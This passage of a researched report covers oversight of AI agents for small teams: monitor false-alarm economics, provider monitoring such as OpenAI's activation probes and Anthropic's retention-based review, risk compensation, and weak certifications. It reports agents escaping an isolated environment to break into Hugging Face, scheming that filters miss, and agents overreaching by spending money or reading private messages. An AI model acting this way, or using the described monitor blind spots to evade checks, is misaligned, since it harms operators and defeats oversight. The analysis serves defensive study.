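| Checkpoint before actions | 3.13% | 39.52% of interventions succeeded |
| No record of inputs and outputs | 6.17% | Operator could explain 0% of failures |
| Partial record | 5.04% | Operator could explain 37.41% |
| Complete record | 3.41% | Operator could explain 78.57% |
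| Full set of tools | 4.48% | Agent completed 84.51% of tasks |
| Restricted set of tools | 0.60% | Agent completed 60.06% of tasks |

Restricting the agent's tools made the largest difference, and a small team can usually do that without the provider's help. But the restrictions also reduced the share of tasks the agent completed from about 85% to about 60%.

Knowing the model's version mattered mainly for explaining failures after they happened. The operator could explain 5.31% of failures when the provider could change the model without notice, 83.00% when the provider announced changes, and 99.87% when the operator could lock the version.

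Lim also counted how many of the 20 access profiles could keep catastrophic failures to 1% or less while the agent completed at least 75% of its tasks. Eighteen could do so with the honest agent, eight with the careless one and seven with the stealthy one. A team may therefore need almost as much access to protect itself from a careless agent as from a stealthy one.

These results are weak evidence about any real business. They come from one author's synthetic model of a payments operator, and some follow from its design. For example, a checkpoint stops actions in the simulation because Lim wrote it to do so. Lim's seven kinds of access can combine in 972 ways, and profiles that lacked one kind may often have lacked others too, so the averages don't isolate the effect of each. Lim presents the exercise as a test of whether partial access can be made measurable, and does not offer the percentages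 as forecasts.

### Who reads the alerts

A team with complete records and a checkpoint still needs someone to decide what to do when the monitor flags an action. Suppose an agent takes 2,000 actions a day and one in 100,000 is harmful, which is about seven harmful actions a year. The team's monitor catches 80% of harmful actions and wrongly flags 1% of harmless ones.

The monitor wrongly flags 1% of the 2,000 daily actions, or about 20 a day. It catches four out of five harmful actions, which produces a true alert about once every 62 days. The founder therefore reads about 1,250 false alarms for each true alert. Most alerts are false even though the monitor isn't especially bad, because harmless actions far outnumber harmful ones and even a small error rate on them produces many false alarms.

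If each alert takes three minutes to read, the founder spends an hour a day on them. At $50 an hour, that costs $18,250 a year, or $3,125 for each harmful action caught. With all its limits in place, the coffee firm could lose at most $3,500 before the weekly check, so the monitor would barely pay for itself even if every harmful action cost the full $3,500.

True alerts also arrive irregularly. The chance that none arrives in any given 62 days is about 37%, so a founder could easily read alerts for two months, find nothing and conclude that the monitor is useless. A tired reader may also dismiss a true alert, much as Anthropic's paid testers refused dangerous commands less often late in a session. If the founder recognised only half the true alerts, the cost of each harmful action caught would double to $6,250.

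The team could let the monitor block flagged actions without human review. This would save the time spent reading them but would also stop 20 legitimate actions a day. A coding agent can often finish its task another way, but a customer will complain if the monitor blocks a refund and it never arrives.

Monitoring fewer actions works better. Suppose only 50 of the 2,000 daily actions could do serious harm, such as payments, deletions and messages to outsiders, and the rest are look-ups and drafts. If all the harmful actions are among those 50, a monitor that checks only them catches as many as one that checks everything, and raises one false alarm every two days. Lowering the monitor's false-alarm rate also helps. The table includes a rate of 0.4%, which Anthropic measured for Claude Code's automated check, and assumes an 80% catch rate throughout.

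| What the monitor checks | False-alarm rate | False alarms per true alert | Reading time per year | Reading cost per harmful action caught |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| All 2,000 actions | 1% | 1,250 | 365 hours | $3,125 |
| All 2,000 actions | 0.4% | 500 | 146 hours | $1,250 |
| The 50 riskiest | 1% | 31 | 9 hours | $78 |
| The 50 riskiest | 0.4% | 12.5 | 4 hours | $31 |

In this example, narrowing the monitor's scope helps more than improving its accuracy, and the team can do it alone because it knows which of its agent's tools can move money or destroy data. But the team may choose the wrong 50. If a quarter of harmful actions fell outside them, the catch rate would drop from 80% to 60%, and the team could not tell from the alerts.

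A second automated check can also reduce the number of alerts the founder has to read. If it cleared 95% of the false alarms from the monitor that covers all 2,000 actions and kept 90% of the true alerts, the founder would read about one alert a day instead of 20, and the overall catch rate would fall to 72%. But someone has to build the second check and test whether it performs that well. With about seven harmful actions a year, the team would need more than a decade to collect 100 examples from its own agent.

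### Why the provider should do more of it

A provider has far more examples. If 100,000 customers ran agents like this one, the provider could see about 2,000 harmful actions a day. A monitor with a 1% error rate would also raise two million false alarms a day, so size alone doesn't solve the attention problem. But a provider can afford specialists to reduce those errors, and each improvement protects every customer. Its warnings also help every customer using the same model, since they are all exposed to that model's faults.

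Harm can also be invisible to any single customer. Anthropic's *Developing Enterprise Frontier Safeguards with our customers* explains that the most sophisticated misuse can spread across many sessions and accounts, so a system that checks each exchange separately and then discards it will miss the pattern. If credentials are stolen, for example, a small firm may not notice an outsider using its account, but the provider can compare the activity with the account's normal use.

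The provider also has access to the model itself. OpenAI's *How we detect frontier model misalignment* (2026) describes an internal monitoring system that starts with probes of the model's activations, the numbers inside the model as it works. The probes take little compute, and OpenAI tunes them to catch as much as possible and accepts many false alarms as a result, according to Diario TI's *OpenAI*, a Spanish-language news report. A second model then reviews the agent's recent conversation and reasoning. If the case still looks serious, an investigating agent reads the full history and can run code to reconstruct events. For sensitive work, another automated step compares the agent's record with network logs before a person is alerted.

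OpenAI also sends the reviewing model a random 5% of the activity that the probes did not flag, because it is still finding out whether the probes detect unfamiliar kinds of misbehaviour. A customer who rents the model can copy the later steps but not the probes.

Over about five months, an earlier version of the system reviewed tens of millions of internal coding sessions and sent human reviewers moderate-severity alerts from about 1,000 conversations, AI News reported. That is roughly seven conversations a day, and many came from OpenAI's own deliberate tests. None reached the highest severity level, which OpenAI reserves for rare cases such as coherent scheming. A large company can therefore keep the reading manageable, but these figures don't measure how much the system missed.

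OpenAI has since replayed the Hugging Face attack through its improved monitors. They raised an alert about 30 minutes after the agents left their isolated environment, more than 30 hours before the agents had broken into Hugging Face. Diario TI notes that OpenAI ran the replay itself and has published no independent validation. The monitors had an advantage in this test because OpenAI improved them after studying the attack.

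### What providers now monitor

When OpenAI released GPT-6 Astra, it announced that it had added monitoring to all use of the model with tools in its "external deployment", and that this took significant computing power. OpenAI's *Managing frontier AI risk* (2026) says more cautiously that monitoring of its frontier models covers most internal and external settings.

For a team that builds its own agent, the level of monitoring depends on how its software connects to the model. According to OpenAI's *Misalignment monitoring*, a guide for developers, the system looks for agents that may have misread their instructions when they handle sensitive data or make destructive changes. It can stop a conversation if the connection lets OpenAI follow that conversation from one request to the next. Otherwise, OpenAI can send an alert but does not automatically stop the agent. Requests through Chat Completions,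 one of OpenAI's interfaces for developers, get no misalignment monitoring, although other safety checks apply. A founder who read only the announcement could easily believe that the firm's agent had protection it lacked.

OpenAI warns that even where the system can stop an agent, an action may finish before the monitor identifies a concern, and stopping the conversation does not undo it. Lim describes the same limitation, which is why the customer still needs its own checkpoint. OpenAI also warns that the monitor can miss problems and flag legitimate work, and tells developers to keep human approval for consequential actions.

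The customer has to investigate any alert. In ChatGPT and Codex, the user can often read an explanation and allow the conversation to continue, according to OpenAI's *Why was my chat paused or ended as a precaution?*. Developers get less explanation, since an alert gives at most a category of concern and does not describe what happened. They must also set up a server to receive alerts centrally. OpenAI recommends that they keep their own records and have someone compare the agent's actions with the intended work.

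Anthropic has concentrated more on misuse. For its most capable models, including Claude Fable 5.2, it keeps prompts and answers for at least 30 days by default and uses automated systems to check them for harmful content, according to its *Covered Models*. The policy applies even when customers use the models through another company's cloud service.

In November 2026 Anthropic opened a public beta of Enterprise Frontier Safeguards, which lets eligible customers keep this data in their own cloud storage. Automated systems search the data for suspicious patterns, including attempts to develop cyber or biological weapons and signs of stolen credentials. Pogorelec (2026) reports in *Anthropic wants to catch rogue AI activity without retaining your data* that the system can also help detect agents that exceed their users' intentions, for example by exploiting a software flaw to enter a database.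 An agent that issued an extra $30 of false refunds a day would probably go unnoticed, because each refund would look like ordinary work.

### Privacy and the return of the alerts

Monitoring across sessions requires someone to keep the data, and many customers have promised their own clients that no outside company will keep it. Under zero data retention, a provider keeps no copy of a customer's prompts or the model's answers once it has processed them. Anthropic found that many customers, especially in regulated industries, had difficulty using models that required retention. A small law or accountancy practice could have the same difficulty, with less power to negotiate than a large bank.

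In August 2026, Anthropic required businesses to accept 30 days of data retention for Fable 5 and Mythos 5, while OpenAI said it could serve its most advanced models safely without keeping customers' data (Axios, *OpenAI previews zero-retention safety system as Anthropic requires data logs*, 2026). Both companies have since turned to automated systems that can search for patterns across conversations without their staff reading the content. OpenAI's *Offering Zero Data Retention for frontier models* (2026) describes a version in which OpenAI learns only the category and severity of a problem, and the customer investigates using its own records.

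Under Anthropic's system, the customer's security team reviews the flagged transcripts and reports back to Anthropic, according to Abdullahi in *Anthropic’s Claude Misuse Beta*. This answers much of the privacy objection because the customer does the reading. Goldman Sachs, whose chief information security officer belongs to one of the groups Anthropic consulted, has staff to review transcripts, but a five-person firm doesn't. The more privately a provider monitors, the more of the reviewing such a firm has to do itself.

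Many small teams won't have the choice. When Anthropic announced the new system, it kept its existing retention policy for non-enterprise subscribers, according to PYMNTS's *Anthropic Revises Enterprise Data Retention Policy After Customer Pushback*. These subscribers get automated review of the data Anthropic holds, but in describing this default arrangement, Anthropic doesn't promise to alert them about their own agents. A firm whose promises to clients rule out retention could use an earlier Claude model if it qualifies for zero retention, but would lose both the newer model's abilities and the monitoring.

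### What the provider doesn't know

A provider also knows little about its customers' businesses. Deleting 5,000 customer records might be a disaster or a routine response to an expired contract. OpenAI therefore treats a flag as a reason to review the agent's work, not as proof that the agent disobeyed. Forrester's *How Fable 5 And Mythos 5 Change AI Security, Data Retention* points out that Anthropic alone sets the scope and sensitivity of its guardrails, so a business still needs its own safeguards for anything else it wants to detect or prevent. Forrester advises companies on such purchases, but the point holds for the coffee firm, since only the firm knows whether a grinder was returned.

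The provider and the deployer should divide the work according to who has the information, because neither can do the other's part well. The provider should look for faults in the model, since a shop using it can't read its activations. It should also look for unusual behaviour across many accounts and signs of stolen credentials, and warn customers about what it finds. The deployer should decide what its agent may do, since a provider can't set a refund limit for every shop. It should then enforce those limits in its own software, keep records and check the results against the rest of its business.

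This division depends on the provider doing work that may conflict with its interests. Monitoring costs money, interruptions annoy paying customers, and an alert about an agent that overstepped is also evidence of a fault in the provider's own product. Metz reports in *Anthropic introduces zero data retention option for firms using advanced AI* that Anthropic acknowledged its retention policy would be unpopular and could hurt its business, especially if competitors did not follow. It adopted the policy anyway, then gave enterprise customers an alternative after they objected. Providers also have reasons to monitor well, because a publicised disaster would drive customers away, but a failure that no customer notices does them little harm.

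Customers can't easily check which incentive is stronger. Lim describes a strict position that a deployer should not count a safeguard as assurance unless it can verify that the safeguard is running, but prefers to match the access a deployer demands to the severity of the harm. For a small team, that could mean treating the provider's monitoring as a useful extra and withholding from an agent any power whose misuse the team couldn't survive if the monitoring failed.

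A team that downloads an open-weight model and runs it on its own computers has no provider monitoring its use, and the model's maker normally sees none of it. Unlike Lim's renting customer, the team can stay on one version, keep every record and inspect the activations, though few small teams employ anyone who could interpret them. If the model has a hidden fault, no company sees enough of its use to notice the same failure in hundreds of places.

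## Does installing a safeguard make people take more risk?

Installing a safeguard can make people take more risk, but studies of bicycle helmets and face masks provide little consistent evidence that it usually does. No published study appears to have measured the effect for packaged AI control. The evidence is stronger that people check an agent's actions poorly, whether or not they have a control package.

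A package could give the coffee firm's founder false assurance in three ways. The founder might feel protected and give the support agent more access. They might stop checking refunds because software now checks them. Or, if the software reports nothing for months, they might take this as proof that nothing is wrong, even if the software could never have detected the problem.

### How much extra exposure cancels a safeguard

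Suppose an agent causes an average of $1,000 of harm a year. A safeguard with catch rate c lets through a share 1 − c of harmful actions, so one that catches 80% reduces the average harm to $200. If the team then multiplies the agent's exposure by k, the harm becomes $1,000 × k(1 − c), which exceeds the original $1,000 when k(1 − c) is greater than 1.

The break-even point is therefore k = 1/(1 − c). With a catch rate of 80%, the team can increase its exposure fivefold before it is worse off than without the safeguard, but with a catch rate of 50% it can only double its exposure. The formula assumes that harm grows in proportion to exposure and that the catch rate stays the same. The catch rate might fall if the team gives the agent new tools that the package wasn't built to watch.

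The coffee firm's limits reduced its largest possible loss from $110,000 to $3,500. If the founder trusted a package enough to restore full access, the largest possible loss would be about 31 times higher, and the package would have to catch about 97% of harmful actions to keep the expected loss as low as it was under the limits.

Suppose a team expands exposure until it believes its risk is back to its original level. If it believes the safeguard catches 95% of harmful actions, it will increase exposure by a factor of 1/0.05, or 20. If the safeguard actually catches 80%, the harm will be 20 × 0.2, or four times what the team meant to accept.

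| True catch rate | Exposure at which the safeguard breaks even | Harm if the team believes 95% and expands twentyfold |
|---|---|---|
| 50% | 2 times the original | 10 times the original |
| 80% | 5 times | 4 times |
| 90% | 10 times | 2 times |
| 95% | 20 times | Unchanged |
| 99% | 100 times | One-fifth |

Small errors in estimating a high catch rate matter because the harm depends on what the safeguard misses. Claude Code's auto mode missed 6% of synthetic attempts to steal data but 17% of real cases in which the agent had overstepped. A team that relied on the first figure when the second applied to its agent, and expanded in the same way, would end up with about 2.8 times the harm it had planned for (0.17/0.06).

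Taking more risk after installing a safeguard can be reasonable. If the team is right about the catch rate, it gets more work done for the same average harm. Anthropic promotes auto mode partly because it lets agents work alone for hours, and reports that Team and Enterprise customers who adopted it ship about 25% more code changes. If their exposure also rose by 25%, auto mode would need to catch only 20% of harmful actions to keep average harm the same. But those customers may have been more productive anyway, and the number of changes doesn't measure how much access the agents had.

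Even if the extra risk only offsets the safeguard's benefit, losses may become rarer and larger. Suppose a team used to lose $10,000 five times a decade. If the safeguard catches 80% of failures and the team puts five times as much at stake, it might instead lose $50,000 once. The average loss is the same, but a firm with little cash could survive the five smaller losses and not the single large one.

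The catch rate may also be much lower for scheming than for ordinary errors. In an earlier example, a team faced expected losses of $1,000 a year from errors and overreach and $50 from a hidden fault in the model. Suppose a filter catches 95% of the errors and overreach but nothing caused by the hidden fault, and the team increases exposure fivefold. The expected loss from errors and overreach falls to $250, while the loss from the hidden fault rises to $250. The total falls by about half, from $1,050 to $500.

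The founder would be right to be pleased. But if all 100,000 teams using that model did the same, their combined loss from the fault, if it were real, would rise from $5 billion to $25 billion. Packages could make each team safer on average while making a shared failure much worse.

### When software replaces a person's check

Installing a control package can also reduce a team's protection if people then check less, even if the agent gets no new access. Suppose a founder catches 90% of harmful actions and a package catches 80%. If their errors are independent, the two together miss 2 in 100. If the founder stops checking, the package misses 20 in 100, twice the 10 that the founder missed alone.

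A careless reviewer adds little protection to an automated safeguard. In Anthropic's experiment with dangerous commands, auto mode blocked 800 that the paid testers had approved, while the testers refused only six that auto mode would have allowed. Removing the testers would have raised the number of missed commands from 110 to 116, out of 1,053.

The testers caught six of the 116 commands that auto mode missed. At their overall catch rate of 13.6%, they would have caught about 16 if their errors had been independent of auto mode's. People and software therefore tended to miss the same commands, so a second check may add less than its own catch rate suggests.

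Some users already skip permission requests, so a safeguard can't make them much less careful. According to Anthropic, Gusto adopted auto mode because the number of approval requests was pushing its engineers towards skipping the checks entirely. For such users, a package can reduce risk even if it makes them feel safer than they are.

### When silence proves nothing

A package can stop harmful actions and keep records that inform the team about its agent's behaviour, but it may do the first well and the second badly. In *Probative blindness and false assurance about safety*, Drew Rae and Rob Alexander (2017) use the term "probative blindness" for an activity that gives people "subjective confidence in safety disproportionate to the knowledge it provides about real problems". An organisation is probatively blind in their sense only if it carries out an activity, such as an inspection, expecting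 to learn something and comes away with its beliefs unchanged, so skipping the inspection doesn't count.

One of their cases is the Boeing 787 battery. The manufacturer, GS Yuasa, CT-scanned every battery for stray debris and wrinkles in the cell windings, and rejected fewer than 1%. In January 2013, batteries on two aircraft failed after short circuits, and one caught fire. Investigators found that the scanner's resolution was set too coarse to show debris or wrinkles. When they took apart batteries already in service, they found many defects.

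The scanner would have passed most of the defective batteries, so its low rejection rate was weak evidence that the batteries were good. An AI monitor can have the same fault. For example, if traffic bypasses a gateway, the gateway's log will be empty even if the traffic was harmful.

How much a lack of alerts should reassure a team depends on how likely the monitor was to detect misbehaviour. Suppose 10 of 100 teams have an agent that is secretly misbehaving, and there are no false alarms. If the monitor would have detected eight of the 10 by now, 92 teams have had no alerts, and two of them have a misbehaving agent. A team with no alerts can lower its estimate of the chance that its agent is misbehaving from 10% to about 2%. If the monitor can't detect this kind of misbehaviour, all 100 teams have had no alerts, and the chance is still 10%.

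A team can partly check whether its monitor works by having its agent attempt something forbidden but harmless, such as a refund above the limit on a test account, and seeing whether an alert arrives. If one does, the monitor can detect that kind of act, though it may miss a disguised version.

Rae and Alexander studied four major accidents, chosen because false beliefs about safety had played a part. Their cases show that probative blindness happens in well-funded organisations with skilled engineers, but not how often. They could also recognise it only in hindsight, using an investigator's report.

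### Helmets, masks and tests

Researchers call taking more risk when one feels safer "risk compensation". In 1975 the economist Sam Peltzman argued that people in safer cars would drive more aggressively and cancel the benefit. *Give PrEP a chance*, a paper on drugs that prevent HIV, notes that later work showed his results to be wrong. Another theorist, Wilde, proposed that people have a preferred level of risk and adjust their behaviour to return to it, which is the assumption behind the twentyfold expansion above.

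Bicycle helmets are one of the best-studied cases. In *Wearing a Bicycle Helmet Can Increase Risk Taking and Sensation Seeking*, Gamble and Walker (2016) had participants wear either a helmet or a baseball cap and told them it held an eye tracker. Those in helmets scored significantly higher on laboratory measures of risk taking, even though the helmet couldn't protect them from anything in the task. This suggests that a safeguard can make people feel safer about risks it doesn't reduce.

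Most other helmet research has not found that wearing a helmet makes people take more risk. *Bicycle helmets and risky behaviour* (Esmaeilikia, Radun and colleagues, 2019) reviewed 23 studies and found that 18 did not support risk compensation, three had mixed results and two supported it. Ten found that helmet wearers cycled more safely. However, cautious people may be more likely to buy helmets, which could hide some risk compensation in studies that didn't assign helmets at random.

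Studies of face masks gave different results in the laboratory and in the field. *Effect of face-covering use on adherence to other COVID-19 protective behaviours* (Millest, Saeed and colleagues, 2024) reviewed 47 papers and found no consistent evidence for or against risk compensation. In 10 of 13 laboratory experiments, people kept less distance from someone wearing a mask than from someone without one, but in five of six field experiments they kept as much distance or more. One of the laboratory experiments also measured how far apart people normally stood. Compared with that distance, they stood farther from unmasked people but no closer to masked ones.

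COVID tests are more like a monitor, because a test provides information without preventing infection. The same review describes a survey at two American universities in which students who took part in testing attended more risky events, especially if they believed that testing protected them, but sociable students may have had more reason to get tested. A randomised trial of antibody tests, which avoids that problem, found no significant change in behaviour after people received their results.

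These studies mostly suggest that a safeguard is unlikely to increase risk-taking enough to cancel its benefit. But packaged control may encourage more of this extra risk-taking, called risk compensation, than a helmet does. *A Comprehensive Evaluation of Cognitive Biases in LLMs* (2024) summarises Hedlund's 2000 review, which concluded that compensation depends on whether people notice the safeguard, think it works, have a reason to change their behaviour, and control the situation.

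A control package with a dashboard is easy to notice, and its vendor tells customers that it works. A founder can give an agent more freedom by changing a setting, and saves time by doing so. A cyclist gains much less by riding dangerously and can feel the danger, whereas an agent with too much access looks no different until something goes wrong.

### How people supervise agents

Earlier experiments on AI coding assistants found that people were overconfident about the results. *From Delegation to Action Approval* (Wu, Wermke and colleagues, 2026) describes one in which participants with an assistant wrote less secure code but were more likely to believe it was secure. In another, experienced programmers believed that AI had sped them up when they had taken 19% longer. These experiments tested the forerunners of today's agents and did not compare people with and without a safeguard, so they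 are only background here.

Wu and colleagues surveyed 203 developers who were using coding agents in August and September 2026. Of the 105 who said they carefully reviewed most or all of the agent's code, 61% often approved at least one kind of action, such as running a destructive command or reading a secret file, without looking closely. The figure was 67% among the other developers, a difference that chance could easily explain. So a developer may inspect the finished code and feel careful while paying little attention to what the agent did to produce it.

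The survey also offers some evidence on whether safeguards lead developers to give agents more freedom. If they did, developers with more safeguards should have reported granting more autonomy. Wu and colleagues tested for this link in 110 pairings of a development activity with a safeguard and found no significant link in any of them. But developers who granted more autonomy tended to approve more actions without close review.

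This is weak evidence against risk compensation, because a survey at one moment can't show what happened after someone installed a safeguard. Cautious developers might both install more safeguards and grant less autonomy, which would hide the effect. The survey also suggests that compensation is likely, because many developers would grant agents more autonomy if they had better safeguards. When asked what would make them do so, developers asked for agents that are bounded, observable or reversible in more than half of the responses.

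Among developers who had heard of at least one security or privacy problem involving agents, 70% often approved some kind of action without close review, compared with 43% of those who had not. The difference remained after the researchers adjusted for how often and how long people had used agents, which matters because heavy users may both hear of more problems and approve more requests. A vendor's warning that its product is imperfect may therefore do little to counter false assurance.

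Wu and colleagues recruited respondents largely through LinkedIn and discarded most of the 583 submissions as duplicate, hasty or otherwise unreliable, so their percentages may not hold for developers in general. About a third of the respondents were freelance or independent, which makes the survey more relevant to small teams than most surveys are. All the answers are self-reported, and people often overstate how careful they are.

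In the closest thing to a direct experiment (Yan 2026, *Do User-Authored Permission Policies Improve Protection Against AI Agent Overreach?*), 113 people from outside the software industry supervised an agent through a simulated day of 18 actions. Seven went beyond what the user had asked for, such as buying a $25 airport lounge pass or reading private messages.

One group had to approve every action. Another decided only on the 10 actions a model had flagged, which included all seven cases of overreach. A third group wrote its own rules first, choosing "allow", "ask" or "never" for each of four categories such as spending money and deleting things.

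| How the group gave permission | Overreach blocked | Overreach approved when the system asked |
|---|---|---|
| Approved every action | 60% | 40% |
| Decided on actions a model had flagged | 54% | 46% |
| Wrote rules in advance | 40% | 67% |

After statistical adjustment, people who wrote rules blocked 20 percentage points less overreach than people who approved every action (95% confidence interval: 8 to 32 points), but their sense of control was not reliably lower. They set 81% of their rules to "ask", then approved most of the overreach they were asked about.

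Perhaps writing the rules made people feel they had already dealt with the danger, but the experiment can't confirm this. People who chose "never" for a category no longer saw requests in it, so only the more permissive people answered those requests. That could explain part of the high approval rate, but not why a smaller share of actions was blocked overall, because that share includes the actions the rules blocked automatically.

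Yan found less sign that an automated reviewer makes people careless. People approved 46% of overreach when a model had flagged it and 40% when every action needed their approval, a gap small enough to be chance. The participants used a simulation with no money at stake, and assignment was not fully random because Yan put some later recruits only in the group that wrote rules. Most importantly for the break-even formula, every group supervised the same 18 actions, so the experiment can show how well people checked but not whether they would have given the agent more to do.

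Users become less strict about approving an AI's actions as they gain experience. Anthropic takes this as a sign of growing trust among Claude Code users, but notes that some may be changing a default setting to suit preferences they already had. In a study of *DoubleAgents* (2025), a system that plans tasks and drafts emails, participants' ratings of their reliance on it rose from 4.90 to 5.75 out of 7 with use. They said its behaviour had become more predictable, which is little evidence that it won't cause rare or deliberate harm.

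In *Let the Agent Do It?*, Salerno, Gao and colleagues (2026) interviewed 18 software practitioners and surveyed 115. They found that how closely people checked an agent depended partly on trust, the importance of the task and time pressure. They warn that someone who repeatedly approves the same request may be doing so out of fatigue rather than trust. A package that turned those approvals into permanent permissions would increase exposure to risk without anyone having decided to accept it.

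### The missing experiment

None of these studies randomly assigned people a control package and measured how much access they then gave their agents. The claim that packaged control makes small teams take more risk is therefore plausible but untested.

A good experiment would recruit small teams that already use an agent and give each team a copy of its own systems with invented records, so that no failure could cause real harm. It would randomly assign the teams to four groups. The first would get a working package. The second would get a dummy package that has the same dashboard but blocks nothing. The third would have the working package running in the background without their knowledge, and the fourth would get no package. Teams would agree in advance that the researchers might withhold some details until the end.

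Comparing the dummy package with no package would isolate the effect of feeling protected, much as Gamble and Walker's disguised helmet did. The hidden package would show how much the software protects when it doesn't change anyone's behaviour.

Each week, the researchers would record the largest loss that each team's permissions allowed and how many actions someone examined before approving them. They would also plant harmful actions to measure the true catch rate, and ask the teams what they believed it was. These measurements would supply every number in the break-even formula. The experiment should run for several months, because people's habits change as they get used to an agent. Another group could receive the working package along with its measured catch rate, to test whether knowing the rate keeps teams from expanding the agent's permissions too far.

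The experiment need not be very large. Suppose about two-thirds of teams have between 0.4 and 2.7 times the typical exposure. Researchers would then need about 33 teams in each group to have an 80% chance of detecting a doubling of exposure, and about 95 to detect a 50% increase. They would need far fewer to detect a fivefold increase, which is enough to cancel a safeguard that catches 80% of harmful actions. A package that catches only a third of harmful actions would need the larger trial, because a 50% increase in exposure is enough to cancel its benefit.

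## When does a certificate or checklist show that a system is safe?

A certificate is good evidence of safety if it requires measures that reduce a known danger, and if an independent assessor checks those measures in use and refuses applicants who fall short. Many certificates don't meet this standard. Small teams still have reason to get them, because customers, insurers and governments ask for proof of safety.

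### Who asks for proof

A small team that sells software to larger companies often has to complete a security questionnaire or show a recognised certificate first. Compliance with a standard such as SOC 2 can decide who wins a contract with a large company or government, according to Inc.'s *The Delve scandal*. A SOC 2 report gives an accounting firm's opinion of a company's security controls. Britain has a government-backed certificate for basic security called Cyber Essentials. Organisations that had used it said a third of their contracts over the previous year required it, according to Pye Tait Consulting's *Cyber Essentials Scheme Impact Evaluation* (2024).

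Insurers often require certain security controls before they will cover a firm, as Adriko and Nurse note in a study that compares insurers' application forms with three security standards. If a founder ticks a box for a control the firm doesn't have, the insurer may later refuse to pay.

Most of a deployer's duties under the EU's AI Act apply to uses the Act classes as high-risk, such as screening job applicants. Article 26 requires the deployer to follow the system's instructions, assign competent people to oversee it, monitor how it works and keep its logs for at least six months. The 2026 Omnibus, a set of amendments, postponed the high-risk rules to 2 December 2027, or to 2 August 2028 for AI built into products that other EU safety laws already cover, according to the National Law Review's *EU Digital Omnibus on AI Enters Into Force*.

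The coffee firm's refund agent is very unlikely to count as high-risk. But a five-person recruitment agency whose agent ranks candidates would have these duties despite its size. If the agency built the ranking system on a rented model and sold it under its own name, it would usually count as the system's provider under the Act and have heavier duties.

Some American states reward companies for following a recognised security framework instead of requiring them to. Ohio gives a company with a programme that follows one a defence against some lawsuits over data breaches. A Texas law in force since September 2025 protects businesses with fewer than 250 employees from punitive damages after a breach if they had a suitable programme. To qualify, a firm with fewer than 20 employees needs simple measures such as password policies and staff training, while one with 20 to 99 needs the basic tier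 of the CIS Controls, a widely used list of security measures.

Texas's separate AI law, in force since January 2026, gives a company a defence if it discovers its own violation through an internal review and substantially complies with a recognised AI risk framework such as NIST's. The law mostly prohibits deliberate misuse, so few small teams are likely to need the defence.

Frontier-safety laws such as Illinois's SB 315 regulate the companies that develop the most powerful models, so they do not apply to small teams that only rent and deploy those models. California's SB 53, for example, covers developers that train a model with more than 10²⁶ computing operations, and its heaviest duties apply only to those with annual revenue above $500 million.

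Installing a control package would not by itself satisfy any of these legal duties. Its logs could help a European deployer meet the six-month rule, and its approval screen could give the person overseeing the system a way to intervene. But the deployer would still have to find a competent person and give them the authority to act. Risk frameworks likewise call for a company to identify its own risks and review how it handles them, which software can't do for it.

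A package might satisfy a customer who asks only whether the team has guardrails. In *AI guardrails are not enough and governance teams should understand why*, Burt, Maietta and Posniewski suggest better questions, including which risks the guardrails don't cover, what evidence shows that they work, and what happens when they fail. They warn that a company relying on guardrails alone may be "managing appearances". All three work for Luminos.AI, which has a commercial interest in AI governance, but a team that had installed a package and never tested it would still struggle to answer their questions.

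### A seal that attracted the wrong websites

TRUSTe sold websites a seal meant to reassure visitors about their privacy. In *Adverse Selection in Online “Trust” Certifications*, Edelman (2009) examined about half a million popular websites to find out whether those with the seal deserved more trust. He used data from SiteAdvisor, a company whose automated systems gave each site a new email address to see how much junk mail followed, and installed the site's downloads on a virtual computer to look for spyware. Edelman served on SiteAdvisor's advisory board.

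Of the 924 sites with TRUSTe's seal, 50 (5.4%) were untrustworthy, compared with 2.5% of sites without it. A seal is evidence that a site is trustworthy only if trustworthy sites are more likely to have it than untrustworthy ones. Here 0.38% of untrustworthy sites had the seal, compared with 0.17% of trustworthy ones, so seeing it should have made a visitor slightly more suspicious.

Edelman attributes this to adverse selection. A site with a poor reputation, or none, has more to gain from a seal, so many such sites will apply if the seal is easy to get. TRUSTe relied mainly on what applicants said about themselves, and it charged the sites it certified up to $7,999 a year. It received 3,416 complaints from January 2003 onwards and concluded that none required a site to change anything.

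TRUSTe (2006) disputed an earlier version of the study, saying that 12% of applicants failed to earn the seal and that every successful applicant had to make changes first. Both claims could be true without contradicting Edelman. Suppose 100 sites applied, the 12 that failed were all untrustworthy, and 5.4% of the other 88, or about five, were untrustworthy too. TRUSTe would have kept out 12 of the 17 untrustworthy applicants, but the sites it certified would still have been less trustworthy than average because so many untrustworthy sites applied.

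A better defence of TRUSTe is that its rules didn't cover everything SiteAdvisor tested. They didn't limit how many emails a site could send, so a site could obey all of them and still fail. But visitors were unlikely to know that, and Edelman argues that they took the seal as a sign of good conduct in general. He also checked whether TRUSTe's sites did badly only because they were more complex and so had more ways to fail. When he compared only sites with downloads or email forms, TRUSTe's were still less trustworthy.

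BBBOnLine, a stricter competitor, did better than TRUSTe. It required each site to belong to a local Better Business Bureau and have a satisfactory record of handling complaints. Only three of its 287 sites in the sample (1%) were untrustworthy, although with so few sites the difference from uncertified ones could be chance. BBBOnLine also charged the sites it certified, so the fee alone can't explain TRUSTe's poor results. But its reviews were slow, it had issued only 631 certificates, and it later closed the programme to new applicants.

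### Scanners that passed a faulty shop

Card companies require online shops to pass regular security scans. A scan should be more reliable than a seal based on the shop's description of itself, because the scanner examines the website. Rahaman, Wang and Yao (2020) tested this in *Security Certification in Payment Card Industry* by building a working online shop with 35 security flaws. Scanners could detect 29 of these from outside, and the card industry's rules required the shop to fix 26 of the 29.

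They had six commercial services scan the shop, fixed only the flaws each service required them to fix, and asked for another scan. All six then certified the shop, although it still had serious flaws.

| Service | Price per year | Flaws found, out of 29 | Flaws left when certified |
|---|---|---|---|
| A | $2,190 | 21 | 7 |
| B | $250 | 16 | 15 |
| C | $2,995 | 17 | 18 |
| D | $495 | 17 | 18 |
| E (not officially approved) | $236 | 16 | 20 |
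| F (not officially approved) | $804 | 7 | 25 |

Paying more didn't guarantee a stricter test. The most expensive service gave the same result as one that cost a sixth as much, because both used the same scanning system.

Some services also certified the shop despite flaws they had found. All six detected that its database was reachable from the internet, which should have meant automatic failure, but only two required a fix. Rahaman and colleagues suggest that services have a commercial reason to be lenient, since a shop that keeps failing may switch to an easier scanner.

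They also scanned 1,203 live websites that accepted card payments and found that 86% had at least one flaw that should have prevented certification. They assumed that most of these sites held certificates, because card rules require them. The sites may have been less dangerous than the 86% figure suggests. The most common disqualifying flaw, found on 63% of sites, was a failure to check code loaded from other websites, which Rahaman and colleagues rated as medium severity. More seriously, about 14% handled sensitive information without reliably encrypting the connection.

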